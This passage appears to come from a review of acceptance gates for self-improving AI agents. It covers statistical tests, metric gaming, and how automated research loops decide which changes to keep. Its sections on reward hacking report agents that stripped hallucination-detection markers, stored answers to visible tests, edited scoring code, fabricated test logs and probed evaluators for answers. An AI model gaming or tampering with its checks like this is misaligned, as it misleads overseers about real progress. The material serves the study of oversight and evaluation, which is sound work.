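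Wu and colleagues demonstrate the gate on an image classifier. The gate accepted the first candidate, which had been trained further at a lower learning rate. In 25,000 test draws, this candidate was right on 3,941 where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the incumbent was right. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but on the test draws it corrected only 401 of the incumbent's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the gate kept the incumbent. On images not used in either decision, the first change raised accuracy by 12.0 points and the second by 0.04.

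The same paper tests the budget in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. When strong candidates won 62.5% of comparisons, a gate with a separate 5% limit for each test made a false acceptance in 4.0% of runs, and the whole-run budget reduced this to 0.15%. The budget also lowered the number of useful changes accepted per run from 5.4 to 5.0, and from 1.3 to 0.3 when the strongest candidates won only 55% of comparisons. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, so the simulated system lost real improvements mainly to avoid harmless changes.

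This drawback grows as the run gets longer. Wu and colleagues prove that the gate will accept only a finite number of changes, even if good candidates keep coming, if each test can draw only a limited amount of evidence (in a sense they define) and the parts of the budget add up to a finite total. Their bound on that number is far too large to predict when progress would stop.

The budget does not solve the reuse problem either. In the image experiment, the gate froze each candidate and then tested it on new random images drawn from the same pool of about 50,000. This validly tests whether the candidate is better on that pool, even after many rounds. But a system that has gradually learned the pool will pass even if it is no better on other images.

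*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate for agents that edit their own instructions and working limits. An accepted edit can change the kind of work the agent goes on to do, so the results measured before the edit may not apply afterwards. The gate subtracts an allowance for this shift from the measured gain and issues a record, called a certificate, of each decision and the budget it used. Sengupta does not prove that the combined rule is safe. The live software-engineering runs did not use this gate because it took too long, so they do not show how well it works.

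### TRUST: limiting the share of bad acceptances

A system that accepts 20 useful changes may be able to afford a bad one. Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, therefore limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, which they call the false evolution rate:

FER = E[bad acceptances / max(all acceptances, 1)]

A change counts as bad if its true score is at least ε below the incumbent's, where ε is the tolerated loss. The designer sets a limit *q* on the share of accepted changes that are bad, and TRUST allocates this limit across the tests in a run. A false acceptance that follows three earlier acceptances makes up at most a quarter of all accepted changes, so TRUST counts only a quarter of that test's error limit against *q*. The next test can therefore be more lenient when TRUST has accepted more changes.

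In the main experiments, *q* is 0.30, ε is 0.10 and a run lasts 30 rounds. If the budget is split equally, each round's share is 0.01. The first test then requires evidence of 100, and a test after three acceptances requires 25. A language model can raise or lower each candidate's share before its test starts. Even if these adjustments are poor, the guarantee still holds because the shares' total stays within the budget.

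The tolerated loss changes what the gate has to establish. PACE needs evidence that the candidate is better, but TRUST only needs evidence that it is not 10 or more points worse. Ties therefore count in the candidate's favour. For each case, TRUST converts the difference between the two scores, *D*, into a number between 0 and 1 and updates the evidence *M*:

*Y* = (1 + *D*)/2, *u* = (1 − ε)/2, *M* becomes *M* × (1 + η(*Y* − *u*)/*u*)

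When the bet η is 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.50. TRUST averages four such processes with bets from 0.10 to 0.75. Five wins, 35 ties and no losses are enough to pass the first test, whereas PACE would require eight wins.

TRUST also corrects for reuse. It raises *u* by β times the chance that the next case appeared in an earlier round. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which allows for reuse inflating the candidate's lead by up to 2 percentage points. If a candidate ties on all 40 cases and every case is a repeat, the correction lowers the final evidence from 9.5 to 5.4.

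The guarantee holds only if this allowance is large enough, and Gao and colleagues cannot estimate it from data. Their experiment reused 20 questions, so a single stored answer could raise the score by 5 points. In a larger pool, each stored answer adds less to the score, but a proposer that learns many answers could still exceed the allowance.

The results also depend heavily on the tolerated loss, ε. In one of the six experimental settings, TRUST accepted no changes when ε was 0. It gained 4.9 points when ε was 0.05 and 11.6 points when ε was 0.10. At 0.15 the gain was again 11.6 points, but 58% of the accepted changes did not improve the agent on the final test, compared with 10% at 0.10.

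### Six settings, 30 rounds, five runs

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other gates, using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They tested both models on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reasoning about passages of text; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They ran each gate five times, for 30 rounds per run, on every combination of model and benchmark. Each decision used up to 40 cases from a pool of 200, and they measured the results on another 300 cases. The table gives the average gain in points and, in brackets, the share of accepted changes that did not raise the score on those 300 cases.

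| Setting | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 (65%) | 10.2 (0%) | 11.6 (10%) |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 (45%) | 26.4 (7%) | 27.7 (0%) |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 (35%) | 29.7 (0%) | 31.5 (0%) |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 (37%) | 13.2 (0%) | 17.2 (0%) |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 (41%) | 28.7 (0%) | 34.6 (0%) |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 (50%) | 26.2 (0%) | 26.5 (7%) |
| Average | 23.6 (45.59%) | 22.4 (1.11%) | 24.8 (2.78%) |

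The remaining two gates used a whole-run budget, as Wu and colleagues propose. One accepted nothing in 30 runs, and the other accepted three changes and gained 2.8 points on average. The budget allowed a generous 50% chance of a false acceptance over the run, but the gates used statistical bounds that need a lot of data. To pass the gate that accepted three changes, a candidate had to lead by about 32 points on 40 cases in the first round and about 52 in the last. The betting test that Wu and colleagues also describe would have been much less demanding. With the same budget, and betting half its wealth each time, it would have required six straight wins in the first round and 14 in the last. The comparison therefore shows that these tests were too strict for 40 cases, but not that every whole-run budget would be.

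TRUST cut false acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78%, but its average gain was 1.2 points higher than the greedy gate's. Given the reported standard errors, that difference could easily be chance, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six settings. TRUST's 2.4-point lead over PACE in average gain is clearer. The two methods hardly differ in reliability, as false acceptances occurred in two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's.

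Nearly half of the greedy gate's acceptances were false, but it still did well, partly because Gao and colleagues deliberately gave the starting agent serious weaknesses. On HotpotQA, for example, they instructed it to answer every question with the title of the first article shown. Repairing faults like this brings gains large enough to outweigh many small losses. The greedy gate also accepted more of the candidates that really were improvements, about 51%, compared with 14% for TRUST and 8% for PACE.

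Accepting a change that does nothing also raises the false acceptance rate as much as accepting one that lowers the score by 8 points. The largest drop from any earlier score during a run is a better measure of damage. It averaged 5.0 points for the greedy gate and 0.05 for TRUST. The greedy gate's score rose faster at first but then lost some of its gains, and TRUST's score overtook it in the later rounds.

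A greedy gate is therefore a reasonable choice for a short run that starts from a weak agent, if only the final score matters. A stricter gate is easier to justify when people use the intermediate versions, or when the easy improvements are gone and most new candidates are useless or harmful. TRUST's lead might have kept growing after round 30, when the experiment stopped.

A designer could combine the two by accepting changes freely while the gains are large and requiring more evidence later. TRUST's rule for dividing the budget does the opposite, because each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass. Gao and colleagues did not test a schedule that becomes stricter as real improvements become rarer.

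### How tolerated losses add up

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its measured results. With *q* at 0.30 and ε at 0.10, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses do not count as bad, so ten accepted changes that each lower the score by 3 points would lower it by 30 points in total and leave the false evolution rate at zero.

Gao and colleagues' bound on the largest fall accounts for this by adding up the tolerated losses from every acceptance. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software updates, in which Feng and colleagues call the same problem bio-creep. It did not occur in TRUST's 30-round runs, but a longer run would be at greater risk. After 18 acceptances, the required evidence would fall to about 5.3 unless the designer's cap on leniency prevents it. A candidate that ties on all 40 cases could then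 pass, and a slightly worse one would have a fair chance of passing.

Comparing each candidate with a frozen reference version limits the total loss, as it does for products with many releases. For example, the gate could allow a candidate to be up to 10 points worse than the incumbent but no more than 2 points worse than the reference. Apart from test errors, the system could then never fall more than 2 points below the reference, however many changes it accepted.

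A 2-point limit needs a much larger test than a 10-point one. Suppose two equally good versions disagree on 20% of cases. A test needs about 120 cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that one version is less than 10 points worse than the other. For a 2-point limit, it needs about 3,100. A system could run the larger test after every tenth acceptance instead of in every round, and go back to the reference if the current version fails.

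The reference also has to move up as the system improves. If the system has gained 25 points since the start, a comparison with the original version would allow it to lose all 25 and another 2. RSEA uses a simple moving reference. Its working version can change as long as its score on the held-out tasks does not fall, but the stored best version, which the system returns at the end, changes only when a candidate beats the best score so far. Nguyen and colleagues use no significance test, so a candidate can still replace the stored version because of a lucky score.

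Sengupta applies a similar idea to individual tasks, storing past tasks with the agent's best score on each and limiting how far a new version may fall below those scores. Whichever reference a system uses, the comparison needs its own set of cases that the ordinary rounds don't use. Otherwise, a proposer that has learned the gate's test set could pass both tests with the same memorised answers.

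## When candidates game the measure that admits them

Fresh test cases expose a candidate that has memorised old answers, but not one that benefits from a flaw in how the test measures quality. Suppose a gate scores coding agents by how often their logs contain the line "all tests passed". A candidate that always writes this line without running any tests gets a perfect score, however many tasks the gate uses and however new they are. Raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure is called metric gaming, or reward hacking.

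Testing on more cases reduces noise because luck favours the candidate on some cases and the incumbent on others. A flaw in the measure favours the same candidate every time, so more cases only confirm its higher score. Statistical gates such as PACE and TRUST don't catch the flaw either, because they check whether the candidate really scores higher, and it does. The candidate with the false log wins whenever the incumbent's log records a failure.

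### How selection widens the gap

A small model splits a candidate's score into two parts:

score = quality + exploitable error

Exploitable error is the number of points a candidate gains or loses through flaws in the measure, after noise has averaged out. Suppose that, across candidates, quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and exploitable error has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The table shows how far the highest-scoring candidate is ahead of an average one.

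| Candidates tried | Lead in score | Part due to quality | Part due to exploitable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so it also accounts for 9/25 of the winner's lead. Trying more candidates still finds better ones, but the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount. A longer test would not change these figures.

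Quality can also fall if a few candidates have a very large exploitable error. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coding agent had to write a C compiler. One version was a working compiler that passed 53% of the tests the agent could see and 43% of a hidden set. A later version just stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search selected versions by their visible score, so it chose the stored answers. If the hidden score measures quality, the exploitable error grew from 10 percentage points to 97.

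### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

The same thing happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that keeps an archive of self-editing coding agents. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in very long conversations, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one case it reported six passing tests that it had never run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a fake log like this stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

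The team tried to fix this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code recorded it with special markers. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted a hallucination, because the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent got one point for avoiding hallucinations and, only if it had avoided them, could get a second for using tools in every call to the model. The agents had instructions not to change the markers, and the system hid the checking functions from them.

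Over 150 rounds, the second-best agent averaged 1.67 points. Its lineage had improved the record of tool use and begun to strip made-up results out of the model's text. The best agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect hallucinations, but the model still hallucinated.

A greedy gate would have chosen the agent with the perfect score, and testing it on 300 tasks instead of three would not have changed that. The researchers could see what had happened because the archive records every edit. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect and says preventing such behaviour needs more work.

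### How often a higher score means a better program

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper, the SpecBench team had three language models improve programs over 100 steps. In 43 tasks, the aim was a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The score visible to the agent was the kernel's speed by itself, and the hidden score was how fast a whole model trained with it. In ten other tasks, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. The team counted a result as gaming if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not, which happened in 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the others.

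These rates probably overstate deliberate gaming, because a kernel can be faster by itself and still make no difference to the speed of a model that spends most of its time on other work. But the cause hardly matters when evaluating an acceptance gate, because either way the gate would have accepted a change that didn't help.

SpecBench applies the same idea to larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the written specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. SpecBench measures gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

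Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so a gate that relied on those tests could hardly have told them apart, even though their hidden scores varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features couldn't share information. Such failures were common, while deliberate exploits such as the stored answers were rare. Zhao and colleagues also found gaps of zero among compilers that didn't work at all. A gate should therefore use the hidden score itself, since a small gap can mean that a program fails everything.

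### Stronger models and longer searches

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found instead that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The benchmark alters the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 54% of one set of impossible repository tasks and 76% of another.

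Both results can be right. Most of the SpecBench gap comes from unfinished or poorly connected work, which better programmers avoid. ImpossibleBench leaves no honest way to pass, so it measures whether a model will look for a dishonest way and can find one. As proposers improve, their candidates may therefore have fewer accidental failures but exploit the gate more skillfully.

Training also affects how often a model games its task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited a weakness in the task or its checks in 0.6% of cases, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

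Longer searches tend to make the problem worse. In the kernel tasks, the share of results that improved only on the visible measure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. More steps did not close the gap in SpecBench, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

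The evidence is mixed on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. All 13 models in Thaman's study also exploited harder versions of the tasks more often. But in ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks that were originally easy, perhaps because cheating in a complicated program also takes work.

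### Tests the agent never sees

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible tasks dropped almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored most of the honest performance and stopped the simplest form of cheating, but not the others.

Making the visible tests more thorough is a less reliable alternative. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

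A self-improving system can also use a hidden test to select which version to keep. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues report that the research agent AIDE² selected its rewrites on hidden scores, and its rate of gaming on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%. No matching run selected on visible scores, so the hidden scores may not have caused the fall.

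Like any reused test, a hidden test leaks a little information with every decision. An accept-or-reject answer reveals at most one bit, an exact score out of 100 just under seven bits, and a list marking each of 60 problems right or wrong up to 60 bits. A gate that reports only its decision therefore leaks much more slowly. Srikanth and colleagues also tested their final agents on four outside benchmarks, because they don't treat the hidden scores that guided selection as proof of general improvement.

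Rotating the test cases slows this leak and makes stored answers useless. It does not fix a flaw that every new set shares, such as a detector that relies on markers the agent can remove. Thaman made the closest measurement, randomising the intermediate outputs of tasks as one of four protections. On its own, this reduced exploits by less than either of the two most effective protections, which reduced them by 41.5% and 36.9%.

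### An evaluator out of reach

Telling a model not to cheat works better on some tasks than others. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of short impossible problems, but a similar change on repository tasks cut it only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model an option to stop and ask for human help worked better there, lowering the rate from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A proposer in a self-improving system should likewise be able to report that it has found no improvement.

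Technical barriers don't depend on the agent's cooperation. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents could edit a folder that contained both the model to improve and the program that scored it. Agents changed the scoring in half the runs. None of these changes affected the result when the researchers computed scores with an untouched copy of the program kept elsewhere, although the runs took 25–31% longer. The rate of one half is weak evidence about agents in general, because the study used two small, weak language models and two agent designs, and one design may have caused all the tampering.

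Their scripted attacks also show that one protection is not enough. When only the scoring program was locked, the attacks read the test data during training, and when only the test data was blocked, they changed the scoring. They succeeded every time in both cases and failed only when both protections were in place. When Thaman combined four protections, including stricter checks and less access to files, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

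*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested isolation over longer runs. A coding agent had 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent that solves problems in an area such as mathematics or programming. The correct answers stayed on a separate system, which ran the submissions and returned results for a development set. The final test became available only after development ended. Another language model then searched the code and logs for cheating.

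It flagged five of 117 runs, or about 4%, and none of the five had raised its final score by cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 1.7% in one flagged mathematics run, compared with 25% and 38% in its other two. While building the benchmark, the team also saw an agent extract all 591 science questions in the development set, with their answers, because the evaluator's feedback revealed more than intended. The final test used different questions, so the extracted answers did not help there.

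The low rate depends on the conditions. In a separate stress test, Lu and colleagues withheld the access key that the second agent needed, and seven of eight runs broke the rules. The automatic auditor agreed with a human on all eight, but the sample was small and most of the violations were clear, so the auditor may have missed subtler ones among the 117.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, the checking functions were hidden, but the best agent still defeated them because they relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. The evidence an evaluator uses must therefore be protected too. A record of tool use kept by the surrounding system would have been harder to remove than the markers.

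### Reviewing the changes

People discovered the Darwin Gödel Machine's false success by reading its edits, but they can't read every edit in a long run. Zhong and colleagues had language models review successful attempts at the impossible tasks. The reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% in larger programs. They missed some of it because they accepted agents' claims that a wrong change was necessary for compatibility with older software.

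Suppose one candidate in 20 games the measure well enough to pass the gate unless a reviewer catches it, and the reviewer catches 60% of these. Over 100 rounds, about five such candidates appear and two are accepted. The gate also selects for gaming that its reviewer can't recognise, much as a model trained on its own judgments keeps the errors it can't detect.

Asking the agent to review its own work is even less reliable. In the workshop study, the agent sometimes checked its past edits and scores for signs of gaming, and any warning went into its next instructions.

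| When the agent reviews its work | Gaming, kernel tasks | Gaming, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Chance may explain part of that drop, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing each new best score had the largest benefit on the kernel tasks but the worst result on the others.

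### Several dissimilar measures

A second measure helps if its flaws differ from those of the first. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. It had passed an established suite of over 900 test programs but passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In nearly all the failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected. The established suite contained only valid programs, so adding more of them would not have revealed the problem.

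Suppose the gate in the small model averages four measures, each with an exploitable error of the same size as before but unrelated to the others. The standard deviation of the combined error falls from 4 points to 2. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is then 6.3 points above average in quality instead of 4.5, and its score overstates its lead by 2.8 points instead of 8.0. Four measures with the same flaw would bring no benefit. None of these studies compared a gate using one measure with a gate using several, so the real benefit is unknown.

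Averaging also fails when one error is large enough. In the SpecBench run, the genuine compiler scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden tests, an average of 48%. The stored answers scored 97% and 0%, an average of 48.5%, so a greedy gate using the average would still have accepted them. A veto on any large drop in the hidden score would have rejected them, but every veto also adds false rejections.

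## How automated AI research loops accept changes today

Since early 2026, several groups have let AI agents run machine-learning experiments with little or no supervision and build on the results. Their loops differ most in when the agent can see the score used to judge improvement. Some let the agent check the score as often as it likes, while others show it only after the agent has stopped work.

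### A greedy gate on five-minute runs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits a single file, which contains the model and its training code. A second file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third. The agent then repeats these steps:

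1. It changes the training file, for example by altering the learning rate or part of the network's design.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the validation loss, which shows how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on.
4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The time limit stops a candidate from winning just because it trained for longer. According to the website Garry's List, the loss is measured in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare quite different designs.

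*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours (11%), according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the network that relates words to one another. The software company Apidog reports that further changes from autoresearch brought the time down to 1.65 hours.

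This is a greedy gate, so some of the 20 changes may have been accepted by luck. Suppose no change has any effect and the gate compares each run with the best score so far. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the record, the second one in three and the third one in four, because the record gets harder to beat. Over 700 runs, those chances add up to about six accepted changes. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all 20, but it could explain several. The test on the larger model doesn't rule this out, because it measured the 20 changes together and would have given much the same result if a few of them did nothing. Removing them one at a time, with several training runs for each, would show which ones matter.

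METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, suggests comparing agents' contributions with human progress on public challenges of this kind. On the leaderboard that Karpathy used, changes made before autoresearch had cut the time by 9% in a week, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. The agent's 11% gain is therefore useful but similar in size to the earlier one, although gains usually get harder to find as the code improves.

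Kahn also reports the objection that autoresearch largely repeats AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically finding good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker, because an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over numerical settings and did worse than two standard methods for such searches. If that holds more widely, much of autoresearch's success comes from having a quick test that needs little compute, which would help any search method.

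### A grade that the working agent never sees

Autoresearch improves a model, but the agent doing the research stays the same. AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built at the company Weco AI, rewrites the research agent. Its inner loop resembles autoresearch. A research agent edits code for a task, sees a public score after each attempt, and returns one solution when it has spent a fixed amount of money. The outer loop changes the agent itself:

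1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent's code.
2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks. They cover machine learning, contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the prompts and code of other agents.
3. An evaluator scores each returned solution on private data. The candidate's grade is its average over all tasks and several runs of each.
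4. If the grade is the highest so far, the candidate becomes the incumbent.

The language models' weights never change. Claude Opus 4.7 runs the outer agent and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash runs every candidate.

Using private data changed what the gate accepted. Among the rejected candidates that received a grade, about a quarter had beaten the incumbent on the public scores, so a gate based on those scores would have favored them. The grades are hidden from the agent working on the tasks, but the outer agent sees every earlier one, so the private data still becomes less reliable with reuse.

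In the main eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two repeat runs accepted two and four. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The gate compares each candidate with a stored grade, so by the same reasoning as for autoresearch, 99 rewrites with no effect would produce about four acceptances. The 0.075 rise in grade is more convincing, because the team treats differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise.

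The best evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The comparison is Weco's own research agent, which it had spent two years developing by hand. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Agent | Contest optimisation (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
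| Incumbent after step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final incumbent (step 85) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four evaluations. It clearly beats the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. On FML-Bench the two agents are level, and on MLE-Bench the final agent leads by about one standard error. The weather result looks large but comes from three runs on a single task. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly improved results only on ALE-Bench.

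Many of the changes save money. The final agent gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter by the end of a run, so a fixed budget pays for more attempts. Although the outer loop is greedy, the final agent it produced searches less greedily than the starting agent. It keeps several approaches going at once, whereas the starting agent always built on its best solution.

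The final agent also includes a patch that stops one task's private scoring program from crashing on every test case whenever a single case fails. The patch was harmless and probably made the grade more accurate, but it also shows that the barrier around the evaluator was incomplete. A higher grade after such a patch may not mean that the agent improved.

The fall in gaming, from 55% to 32%, also comes from a small test of 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that uses it. The researchers counted a kernel as gaming if it was more than 2% faster by itself but either lost over half of that speed-up in real training or crashed there. The starting agent gamed 21 of the 38 and the final agent 12. The human-built agent gamed 15, or 39%, only three more than the final agent. One possible cause of the fall is a sentence in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that private data will decide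 its score, but the researchers did not test which change was responsible.

### A better agent or a better improver

In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, even after new versions were accepted. The run therefore shows that a fixed improver can produce a better research agent, but not that the better agent is also better at producing successors.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. They started two groups of three 50-step runs from the incumbent at step 47. The outer agent was that same incumbent in one group and the human-built agent in the other. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. Runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the runs varied too much for the team to say that either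 agent was better.

The result rules out an obvious loss of ability, but it used the step-47 agent rather than the final one. The team says that enough runs for a firm answer would cost too much. There is therefore good evidence that AIDE² produced a better agent, but none yet that the agent is better at making improvements.

### Agents that can query the deciding score

Anthropic's automated researchers work without any written acceptance gate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. It stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

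PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum, and each decided which ideas to pursue. Giving each agent a different broad direction at the start worked much better than letting them all choose freely, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas.

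The correct labels stayed on a separate server, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get the PGR back. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same test. Some agents changed their answer to one test question at a time and saw from the PGR which answer was right. Others trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one. On the programming task, agents avoided the research problem by running the code to find out whether it was correct. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

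Testing the ideas on new data is fairer. The method with the highest PGR also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but not on programming, where the strong model's first guesses, which the method depends on, were much worse. The comparison with people is also limited, because the human researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

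*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents query the deciding score, but adds a language model as a judge. An agent gets a small language model that has had no training in following instructions, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one GPU. The agent can run the benchmark whenever it likes before submitting one trained model. The judge then reads the agent's code. If it finds that the agent trained on test questions or used a different model, the run gets only the original model's score.

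The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models. The untrained models scored 7.5%, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised that to 18.1%. Much of what a score-based gate would count as improvement could therefore come from learning the expected answer format. Newer agents do better, and on one of the four models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the developer's version.

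The judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case, the agent had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model. A gate based only on the benchmark score would have accepted both submissions. Rank and colleagues warn that their judge can produce both false positives and false negatives.

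A-Evolve, a system from Amazon, shows how misleading an internal score can become. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked training code. One agent ran the code unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round, including the recommended settings.

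| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Original training code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by improving results on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Agents in the fourth round were therefore told to try changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. A gate based on the internal score would have kept the third-round model over the better fourth-round one. The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth of about 4,000 entries, just behind the leader's 0.87. The system read the leaderboard after every round, so this score wasn't hidden from it, and a two-decimal score can't show gains smaller than 0.01.

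Later agents get a winning change as a recommendation and apply it to a fresh copy of the original training code, which is never overwritten. In an earlier design, agents built on one another's half-finished work, and chance differences accumulated until the team could no longer tell which changes had helped.

### Scoring the code after the agent has stopped

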